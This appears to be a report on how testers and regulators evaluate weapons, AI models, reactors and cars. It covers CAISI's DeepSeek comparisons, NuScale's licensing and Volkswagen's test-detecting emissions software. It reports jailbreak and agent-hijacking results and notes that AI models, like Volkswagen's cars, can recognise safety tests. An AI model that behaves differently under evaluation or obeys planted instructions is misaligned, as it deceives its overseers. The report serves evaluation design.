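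The main problem on the simulated battlefield was that helicopters fired from beyond the gun's range. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the assessment by Krings's office and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Krings was Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in September 1983. Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The armed services still run these tests, but the Director oversees them from outside the services and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

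Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code gives the Director access to any Defense Department records and data that he or she considers necessary for the job. This access made a second opinion on the Sergeant York possible. If Krings's office had received only the Army's official assessment, it would have read that the gun was significantly better than the old one. However, the Director can see a contractor's internal files only to the extent that the department has obtained them.

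The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, section 4171, bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational tests. Before the decision on full production, the Director must report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defense secretary and officials below him make that decision. The Director cannot veto it, but officials who approve production despite a bad report know that Congress has read the report too.

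The same section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* bars the contractor's employees from helping to run these tests, except for work they would also do in combat, such as maintaining the weapon. This seems sensible, because a realistic test should include the company technicians who will repair the weapon in wartime, but not company employees who process the results. In a short test of the Sergeant York in 1984, the contractor both repaired the gun and processed the results.

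The law would have changed the Sergeant York's history if Congress had passed it before the Army decided to produce the weapon. But the law still allows a service to build a limited number of weapons before testing is complete, and each one built makes cancellation harder.

The office also needs people. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section requires "sufficient professional staff" but lets others decide how many. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, though its legal powers stayed the same.

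The effects are still hard to measure. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. The office had not delivered it by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), an article about a GAO review. GAO also pointed out that some weapons now go through a fast-track process outside the office's formal mandate, and that the office relies on a contractor's system to store its test data. A smaller staff will probably find it harder to make up for these weaknesses, but nobody has yet shown publicly that a faulty weapon got through because of the cuts.

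### What makes a comparison fair

The two contests suggest that an evaluator has to test every product under the same conditions and count results by the same rules. Evaluators should decide before the test which trials will count and how to define an attempt. Otherwise, disputes like the one over the Sergeant York's 51 trials will recur with any product that has powerful supporters.

Test opponents should behave like real ones. *YF-16 The Birth of a Fighter*, a history on an enthusiasts' website, notes that the two prototypes flew against the Air Force's current fighters and against Soviet-built MiG-17s and MiG-21s that it had acquired, but never against each other. This was more useful to a buyer worried about MiGs than flying the two candidates against each other would have been.

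Keeping the test tasks secret mattered less for fighters than it does for software. General Dynamics and Northrop knew the Combat Relevant Tasks in advance, but this did little harm, because an aircraft can pass a turning test only by turning well. An AI model may reproduce answers from its training data, and software can behave differently when it detects a test, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars. Evaluators of such products therefore need tasks the maker has never seen.

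Even a fair comparison may not tell a certifier how a system will perform in use. In 1988, GAO found another Army air-defense competition objective and adequate for choosing the best existing system, but it still wanted more operational tests of the winner in realistic conditions. A comparison at a few fixed points also doesn't find a system's limits. Michael O'Connor, a former Air Force flight-test engineer, says testers look for an aircraft's limits by starting with the conditions they trust most and moving outward in small steps. The results determine what ordinary pilots may do. He recommends the same approach for AI, though he accepts that a model's limits are harder to map and may shift as the model changes.

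### CAISI's comparisons of AI models

The nearest thing to a government fly-off for AI is a comparison published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some private. CAISI also tests American companies' models under agreements with them.

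*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

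*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's published model weights on its own machines. This gave CAISI white-box access without asking the developer. It could also tell that the censorship it saw came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models that outsiders normally reach through their developers' services, which may add extra filters. Part of the gap in jailbreaking could therefore come from comparing a bare model with a protected one. That difference would still matter to a business choosing between them, but it would be weaker evidence about the models themselves.

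The jailbreak result is also much stronger evidence against DeepSeek than in favor of the American models. A model that can be jailbroken with a common technique is plainly easy to misuse, but one that resists it on 92% of requests has only passed an easy test, like a gun that can hit a drone flying straight. A skilled attacker would keep changing the wording, and CAISI's figure gives little idea of how often that would work on the American models. CAISI also did not set a level that would count as safe enough.

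CAISI was independent of DeepSeek but not neutral. The administration's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it makes outside checks more important. Others can check the results on the public benchmarks, but not easily on the private ones. The Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the evaluators called the findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

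The later comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro was better designed in some respects. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that suited its conclusion. It ran the weights on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It also controlled the software the models worked through and how much computation they could use on each task. These choices affect scores a good deal. CAISI noted that its results on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences like these.

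According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. The difference came largely from the choice of tasks. On six public benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, V4 was within five points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. On the two sets of tasks that CAISI described as held out, V4 scored 44% to Opus's 60% on one and 46% to 63% on the other.

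One explanation is that V4 had seen some of the public questions, or similar ones, during training. But the held-out tasks also required different skills, and V4 may be worse at those. One set involved rewriting software in another programming language, and the other consisted of abstract puzzles. CAISI cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right, and could not easily tell even with complete access to the weights. It would need to see DeepSeek's training data, which the company did not publish with the weights.

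CAISI combined the results into a single score for each model, using a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus's odds were about three times V4's. The scores depend on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. None of these fields covers whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a model could score higher while becoming less safe.

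Scores from different times are also hard to compare. When CAISI (2025) tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, it used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek, and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Evaluators have to replace questions as they leak, and each replacement makes new scores less comparable with earlier ones. Rerunning older models on the new questions would solve this, if the evaluator still has access to those models. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

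## Reactor licensing and the regulator's own calculations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot stage a serious accident in a working reactor, such as breaking a pipe to see whether the fuel melts, so it judges safety claims about such accidents mostly from the applicant's calculations. Its staff question those calculations, compare them with experiments on smaller equipment and, when the issue is important enough, redo them with the agency's own computer programs.

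The NRC used all of these methods on a small reactor from NuScale Power, an Oregon company that applied for certification in December 2016. Up to 12 of its reactor modules would share one pool of water. Water circulates through the core without pumps. Hot water rises through a central chimney called the riser, gives up its heat to the steam generators and sinks through the downcomer, the gap between the riser and the vessel wall. In an accident, valves open and steam escapes into a surrounding steel container, where it condenses on the cold wall and flows back to the core. NuScale claimed that this would keep the core safe for 72 hours without electricity or operator action.

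### How the NRC checks a calculation

The main document in an application is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant, lists the accidents it must survive and gives the calculated outcome of each. NuScale counted over 12,000 pages in its application, with 14 separate reports on particular topics and more than 2 million pages of supporting material for the NRC to audit. The company spent over $500 million preparing the application. The NRC also bills applicants for its reviewers' time, and 14 months into the review NuScale expected that bill to reach $55 million to $65 million.

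The staff finished the review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) counts 29 "highly challenging issues" in the review. Some arose because NuScale had applied before finishing the design. It had not completed the piping design or the tests of its new emergency valves, and the tests it ran during the review led to numerous changes to them.

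When reviewers find a gap, they send the applicant a formal written question. The NRC wanted answers within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that target about 70% of the time for the main application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues. Question 8930 was about how boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction, would move through the reactor after the emergency valves opened. The NRC sent it partly because NuScale's answer to an earlier question had not resolved the issue. According to a letter from NuScale, the company answered in September 2018 and replaced its answer in July 2019 and again that November.

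Answers of this kind usually summarize a calculation. To see the calculation itself, the staff hold an audit, in which they read the applicant's working files and question its engineers. They audited NuScale at its offices in Corvallis and through an electronic reading room. The files stay with the applicant, but it must formally submit any information that the NRC needs to support a safety finding. The staff can therefore look through far more material than an application could hold, but outsiders can't see most of what persuaded them. Even the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, wanted better records of audit discussions, so that the NRC's advisers could refer to them. The NRC concluded that its staff had sometimes sent written questions too early, when an audit might have made them unnecessary.

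NRC rules also require an applicant to demonstrate that each safety feature works and that the features work together. NuScale could test a valve by itself, but it tested the whole system on a smaller, electrically heated model. Such a model can't reproduce everything at once. In a shorter vessel, for example, water takes less time to rise, and the walls lose more heat for each liter inside. Engineers therefore use the model mainly to check a computer program. If the program correctly predicts what happens in the model, they have some reason to trust it for the real plant, as long as the same physical effects dominate in both.

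Finally, the staff can run their own simulations, a practice called confirmatory analysis. The NRC has a program called TRACE that calculates flow, boiling and pressure inside a reactor, while NuScale used one called NRELAP5. Running a second program can expose an error in the applicant's. The staff can also change the applicant's assumptions, which often reveals more, because even an accurate program can give a reassuring result if the assumptions are wrong.

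### The boron problem

Boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons, which limits the chain reaction. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into almost pure water. In NuScale's design, some of that water collected in the downcomer, next to the core. If something pushed it into the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

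The NRC's staff had been asking about boron since 2018, but an independent committee of outside experts drew attention to the downcomer in early 2020, about three years into the review. NuScale then wrote an internal report on how it had missed the problem, and the staff audited that report. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reported that the committee told the NRC it could not give a final verdict on the design's safety while the issue remained open.

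The NRC's division of the work probably helped to hide the problem. Separate branches reviewed separate chapters, and the NRC later admitted that reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, by contrast, made a first pass through the chapters and then picked five subjects that cut across them, including boron, according to its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020). The FAA had a similar difficulty with MCAS, whose description was scattered among many documents.

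NuScale responded by adding holes to the riser, so that water containing boron could mix into the downcomer, and by changing the settings at which the emergency valves opened. It also calculated that during a small leak the water would not fall below the holes before the valves opened. According to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, an internal response to a reviewer's objections, the company had first wanted to use normal operating conditions for this calculation, but the staff insisted that it allow for uncertainties.

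The staff still disagreed with parts of the result, so they did their own analysis and found one case in which the water fell below the holes. It involved a very small pipe break, an unusually cold pool and valves at the worst end of their tolerances. They accepted the design anyway, because this combination was unlikely and because the control rods would keep the reactor shut down if they all went in, although NRC analyses normally assume that one rod sticks. This was a concession to NuScale, but the staff at least knew about a case that the company's calculation had not shown.

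The holes solved only part of the problem, because the water level dropped below them once the emergency valves opened. The downcomer could then lose most of its boron within a few hours. The main danger was that operators trying to bring the reactor back to normal would inject water and push the diluted water into the core.

### A reviewer's dissent

Shanlai Lu, an NRC staff engineer, refused to endorse the relevant parts of the safety evaluation. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, Lu (2020) reported preliminary calculations that he and several colleagues had made, partly by hand and partly with NuScale's own computer model of the plant. The calculations suggested that diluted water could fill the core in less than a minute if operators turned on a water spray at the top of the reactor.

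Lu also challenged NuScale's analysis of what would happen if the operators did nothing. NuScale assumed complete mixing between the core and the boron-rich water just above it, and concluded that the chain reaction would not restart. When Lu assumed that only 95% of the water returned from above, the reaction restarted after about 9 hours with one control rod stuck, or about 20 hours with all the rods in.

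Experiments could not easily settle this. NuScale cited tests at VEERA, a Finnish facility where the fuel bundle was 12 feet tall with about four inches of water above it. NuScale's core was 6 feet tall with 10 feet of water above it, so Lu thought the results were a poor guide. The NRC supervisor replied that the tests were meant only to show that boron mixes well wherever water is boiling, which did not depend on those dimensions. NuScale had used its own design to calculate where boiling would begin.

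They had a similar argument about how much boron the steam would carry away. NuScale's formula came from German tests in which water flowed almost 100 times faster than in NuScale's reactor, and it gave about half the boron loss found in two other sets of data. Neither side disputed the measurements, but the supervisor thought those two sets described a theoretical maximum that NuScale's reactor would not reach.

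Lu then estimated how often an operator's mistake might damage a core. He put the frequency of a suitable pipe break at one in 1,000 per year. Only about a third of each fuel cycle had enough boron for the problem to arise, and he put the chance of the mistake at between one in 1,000 and one in 100. With the higher chance, the result is:

1/1,000 × 1/3 × 1/100 ≈ 3.3 in a million per year

Lu's upper figure was ten times higher, at 33 in a million. He described the first number as a minimum, which may explain the difference, but he did not show how he reached the upper figure. Even 33 in a million would meet the NRC's goal for new reactors of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation, but it would be far higher than the risk NuScale claimed. The company's original risk assessment had left out boron dilution.

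The supervisor answered that starting an injection took several deliberate steps, so the NRC should count such errors in the overall risk assessment, not among the accidents the design had to withstand. The NRC's research office had studied the problem separately and found that a severe surge from injecting water into the riser required a pipe break, failures of the control rods and emergency valves, and then an operator who injected water much faster than normal. The staff considered this sequence highly unlikely. Lu wanted NuScale to add a system that would supply boron without power or operators. The supervisor thought this unnecessary and said it was not the NRC's job to dictate a particular design change.

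In July 2020 the advisory committee recommended certifying the design, but it wanted a convincing recovery procedure before anyone got a license to build a plant. In October one of its members, Jose March-Leuba, was still concerned. His *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) listed three ways diluted water might reach the core that, as far as he knew, nobody had fully analyzed. In November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020) formally disagreed with parts of the staff's response. The NRC certified the design in 2023.

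The experts never fully agreed, but the NRC has published the committee's objections, as well as Lu's report and his supervisor's reply, apart from some confidential figures. Anyone who later applied to build the plant, or opposed it, could see which assumptions were in doubt.

### The design approved in 2025

By then NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460, with up to six modules producing 77 megawatts each instead of about 50. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) explains that NuScale dealt with the boron problem by putting holes in the riser at several heights and placing baskets of boron in the steel container, where returning water would dissolve the boron.

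NuScale calculated only a small margin before the chain reaction could restart, although it said its assumptions were pessimistic. The NRC's staff checked the mixing with their own fluid-dynamics simulations and concluded that the reactor would stay shut down. The committee agreed, but recommended that NuScale calculate how much extra margin its pessimistic assumptions provided.

The baskets serve much the same purpose as the system Lu had proposed five years earlier, which shows that a solution of this kind was practical. Their use doesn't prove that his risk estimate was right, since the new reactor was more powerful and the change also let NuScale avoid an exemption it had needed for the first design.

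The NRC (2025) announced the approval on May 29, 2025, two months ahead of schedule. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, called the review time of just under two years a record. That count starts in July 2023, when the NRC accepted the application. NuScale had submitted it by the end of 2022, but the staff asked for more information before accepting it. The process took about 29 months from submission.

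The review was quicker largely because the staff and the committee focused on what had changed since the first design. The committee held 70% fewer meetings and wrote one letter instead of 28. Reviewing only the changes had gone badly with the 737 MAX, but here the committee went back to the subjects that had worried it in 2020, and NuScale had finished the valve tests that were missing the first time.

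The approval also carries less legal weight than the 2023 certificate. Power Magazine explained that it is a decision by the NRC's staff and that the agency can reopen the issues when a company applies to build or operate a plant.

### Accurate information and unannounced inspections

All of this depends on the applicant being honest about its own files. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* requires the information an applicant or license holder gives the agency, and the records it has to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A company must also tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with significant implications for public safety. A parallel rule, in the eCFR's *§ 52.6 Completeness and accuracy of information*, covers the part of the regulations under which NuScale applied.

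A company breaks the two-day duty only if it has recognized that the information is significant, so a company that misjudges a warning sign doesn't break it. Neither duty could have made NuScale report the downcomer problem before the company noticed it. The rules punish concealment and carelessness, but reviewers still have to find what the company has overlooked.

NRC inspectors can also inspect a site in person once the company has a construction permit or an operating license. Section 50.70 requires the company to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must identify themselves and follow the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. An EU rule on access to AI models uses a similar comparison with employees.

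At nuclear power plants, the company must also ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* gives this wording as of January 2025, and CustomsMobile's copy had the same access rule in February 2026. A guard at the gate may not warn the control room, so the inspector is more likely to see how people work when they aren't expecting an inspection.

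The access rule specifically includes resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at a plant full time. The company gives them office space and, according to the official text from the GPO (2014), the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Resident inspectors come to know a plant well enough to notice when something is unusual. They may also grow too friendly with the people they inspect, which is partly why the NRC moves them to other sites after some years.

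These inspection rights would not have helped much with the boron problem. NuScale was seeking approval for a design, so it had no plant to inspect, and the error was in its analysis.

### The British safety case

In Britain, the company that will run a nuclear plant has to make a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for what the company is about to do with it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues a site license with 36 standard conditions, one of which covers safety cases. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves them a good deal of freedom over how. US rules specify more of the requirements in advance, although the NRC also accepts alternative methods.

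Under a British site license, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the operator to get its consent before certain stages, such as pouring the first concrete for the reactor building or starting to commission the plant. The operator has to update its safety case for each stage. The United States also uses stages, through either a construction permit followed by an operating license or a combined license that still requires the company to pass specified inspections and tests before it loads fuel.

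The British approach has an advantage for problems like NuScale's, because the operator must explain how the whole plant stays safe, not only how each part meets a rule. It also gives ONR a natural point to demand missing evidence. But a safety case can become a formality. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. ONR examines only samples of a safety case, so it too needs engineers who can spot a weak argument.

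### Faster licensing

Two US presidents have recently approved measures to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, set deadlines for some applications and told the NRC to work more efficiently. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, went further by directing the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to cap its review fees. The NRC approved the US460 only six days later, so the order can't be the reason that review was quick.

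The order would also make some reviews less thorough. It limits the advisory committee to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" and calls for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested. On that route, the NRC would not re-examine risks those departments had addressed. This would avoid duplicate work, but the NRC could inherit another agency's mistakes, as foreign regulators did when they relied on the FAA's findings about the 737 MAX.

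The industry has a serious case for faster, cheaper reviews. In 2021 the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that the NRC's charges were heading toward $100 million for each new design, even though the newer designs were safer. It wanted reviews to take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. NuScale argued that the staff spent time on extremely unlikely events partly because the rules never define a "credible" accident. If licensing costs keep a safer reactor off the market, people will continue to rely on older reactors or fossil fuels.

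NuScale's first application also shows how a deadline could cause a regulator to miss a problem. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* says the application was accepted in March 2017. NuScale gave its first answer to question 8930 eighteen months later, in September 2018, and the committee did not raise the downcomer problem until well over a year after that. If the NRC had approved the design on an 18-month schedule, it would probably have done so without knowing about the problem.

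Supporters of the deadline can fairly reply that NuScale applied too early, and that a strict timetable would push companies to finish their designs and tests before applying. The order also allows the deadline to be paused when the applicant is at fault. Well-prepared applications seem to move faster. In 2021 the NRC set a 21-month schedule for reviewing Kairos Power's test reactor, which it attributed to the quality of the application and the company's early discussions with NRC staff.

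A deadline is much less dangerous if the regulator can reject an incomplete application and refuse approval while an important question is still open. The NRC has the legal power to do both, but with the White House pressing for quick approvals, its staff may think they must approve the application by the deadline.

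## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the product that recognised the test

A car's exhaust is easy to test, unlike a reactor accident. An official can put the car on a test bench and measure what comes out of the tailpipe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed such tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

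### The certificate and the published test

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for each model year before it can sell its cars in the United States. To get one, it tests a car on a chassis dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a fixed speed profile, and the carmaker submits the emissions measurements to EPA, which can repeat the test in its own laboratory. The main city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour. Other tests cover harder acceleration and the use of air conditioning. California has its own standards, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces.

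EPA publishes the speed profile and test conditions so that anyone can repeat the test and every carmaker faces the same one. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing them also lets a carmaker program a car to behave differently during the test.

EPA rules try to prevent this through disclosure. *VW Diesel Crisis*, a timeline on Cars.com, explains that carmakers must tell the agency about any "auxiliary emission control device", meaning anything that adjusts the emission controls according to conditions such as engine temperature or load. Most cars have them, and Scientific American gives the example of software that adjusts the engine for a steep hill or a heavy load. A device is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. It is exempt if the official test substantially includes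 those conditions, or if the device protects the car from damage or accident, goes no further than starting the engine requires, or applies only to emergency vehicles.

Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. At the time, the EPA tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

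### How the software detected a test

Contag and colleagues worked out Volkswagen's method from the engine computer's software and from technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. The German supplier Bosch built the computer and wrote its code, and Volkswagen chose the settings for each model. The documents call the test detector the "acoustic condition". In a version from 2009, it worked roughly like this:

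1. When the engine started, the computer checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that almost any start qualified. The computer then used its test settings by default.
2. Once the car passed a set speed, the computer started a timer. It also tracked the distance the car had covered.
3. It compared the two with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by that time.
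4. If the car's distance fell outside a pair of curves, the computer ruled out that test. Once it had ruled out all seven stored profiles, it switched to its road settings.

In mathematical terms, if d(t) is the distance covered after time t, a test remained possible only as long as

d_min(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_max(t)

A driver on a highway would soon cover more distance than the city test allowed, and a driver stuck in traffic would cover less. The computer could also switch after a set time or number of engine revolutions.

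Starting with the test settings was safer for Volkswagen, because if the computer had mistaken a test for an ordinary drive, the car would have failed in front of a regulator. When it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car ran cleanly for a while and nobody noticed.

The switch changed the fuel injection and how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, though it had to last 120,000. Cheating therefore let Volkswagen avoid the problem of reducing nitrogen oxides without wearing out the filter too soon.

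Volkswagen kept improving the detector. Contag and colleagues found four versions, apparently from December 2014, that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, since a car isn't steered on a test bench. CARB was investigating the company's cars by then.

### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. European Commission researchers had found that diesels in Europe emitted four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and the ICCT wanted to know how similar cars performed under the stricter American limits. The university was awarded about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thiruvengadam (2019), another member of the team, said luck played a major role in the project.

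*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars, identified only as Vehicles A, B and C. The researchers rented two, borrowed the third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens. Vehicle A stored nitrogen oxides in a trap that the engine regularly cleaned out. Vehicle B and the larger Vehicle C injected urea into the exhaust to break down the nitrogen oxides.

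The team put portable gas analyzers in each car and drove on up to five routes: a highway and city streets in Los Angeles, a mountain road nearby, and city streets in San Diego and San Francisco. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. Dividing the average results by that limit gives these multiples:

| Route | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
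| Los Angeles streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego streets | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The team also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometers from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, mostly on highways, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. It sometimes met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on.

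Both Volkswagens passed the city test at CARB's laboratory, emitting about half the permitted amount or less, so a broken part was unlikely to explain the road results. Faulty instruments could not explain them either, because the portable equipment measured about a fifth less nitrogen oxides than CARB's when Thompson and colleagues ran the two together on Vehicle B. The road tests also began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since the cars' emission controls work poorly when cold.

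The report suggested, among other things, that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst or inject too little urea. It warned against generalizing from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Vehicle C also reached almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, so it was reasonable not to treat a high reading on one difficult route as proof that a maker had cheated.

### How regulators got an admission

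EPA and CARB asked Volkswagen to explain the results. In December 2014 the company recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem, but CARB tested updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen then offered several technical explanations, none of which fitted the measurements. Prosecutors later said Volkswagen employees had followed a strategy "to disclose as little as possible", Automotive Fleet reported.

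The agencies eventually made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after that, according to EPA's notice of violation. A manager formally admitted it at a meeting in El Monte, California, on September 3, 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company told the agencies its cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

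The threat worked because further delay would cost Volkswagen sales. For more than a year, the company could keep selling cars while it argued about the road tests, and the agencies had to work out what was wrong. When they held back the certificates, Volkswagen had to supply the explanation or lose a year's diesel sales. The agencies could apply this pressure every year because the certificates were annual. An aircraft type certificate has no yearly renewal, so the FAA would have to suspend or revoke it to apply similar pressure.

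The power to withhold a certificate is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know anything is wrong. EPA had approved Volkswagen's diesels every year since the 2009 models because their laboratory results looked good. Even in 2015, the threat to withhold a certificate could only stop new sales, and hundreds of thousands of the cars were already on the road.

On September 25, 2015, a week after the notice of violation, EPA told all carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). It then tested every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model on the US market. According to My Auto World's *EPA Notify Volkswagen AG of Additional Violations*, the new procedures led directly to a second notice in November. This notice covered cars with larger, 3.0-liter engines, which the Congressional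 Research Service says emitted nine times the limit. Volkswagen and Audi soon conceded that the problem affected all their 3.0-liter diesels from the 2009 to 2016 model years, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* put the number of affected cars in the US at about 590,000.

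### What different powers could have caught

Volkswagen broke a duty to disclose that was already in force. In March 2007 its employees described the emission controls in detail to EPA and CARB but left out the planned defeat device. A disclosure rule can't stop a company that is willing to lie, but it makes the omission illegal and spares the regulator from guessing what every piece of software is for. It probably works better on honest companies that push an exception too far.

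Inspecting the code could have exposed the device, but only if someone had known where to look. A premium car may contain 100 million lines of code, and the name "acoustic condition" sounded harmless. The Bosch documents would have been more useful to an inspector than the code alone. They include a diagram of the distance curves, and an engineer who recognized the official test in those curves could have asked what the test had to do with noise.

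Once Contag and colleagues knew the pattern, they wrote a program that searched for it and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software images, at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on a bench. But the program looked only for distance curves, and Fiat's 500X used a simpler method, which the team found by hand. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap less often. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, but a timer has much the same effect, even if it arguably doesn't detect anything.

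Road tests can catch either trick without anyone reading the code, because they measure what the car emits on the road. They would have been the best protection against Volkswagen's device, but US rules did not require them for cars. EPA did check cars already in use, but on a test bench, where the software could recognize the test. Traffic, hills and driving style affect road test results, so regulators need to repeat the tests and allow some margin. They also need to vary the routes, since a maker that knew a fixed route could program a car to recognize it, just as some AI models can recognize a safety test.

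Road results also don't show what causes high emissions. West Virginia's team could not tell whether the cause was a defeat device or a badly designed catalyst. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a later method that uses a series of vehicle tests to identify suspicious changes in emission controls. A regulator could use such tests to decide which part of the software the manufacturer must explain.

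The researchers rented their cars, so they didn't need Volkswagen's permission. Renting also removed the risk that Volkswagen, knowing about the road tests, would supply cars loaded with cleaner software. Getting cars without the maker's help probably mattered less in this case than it first appears, though, because Volkswagen put the device in the cars it sold, and an ordinary car from the company would have failed on the road too.

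### Europe's repairs

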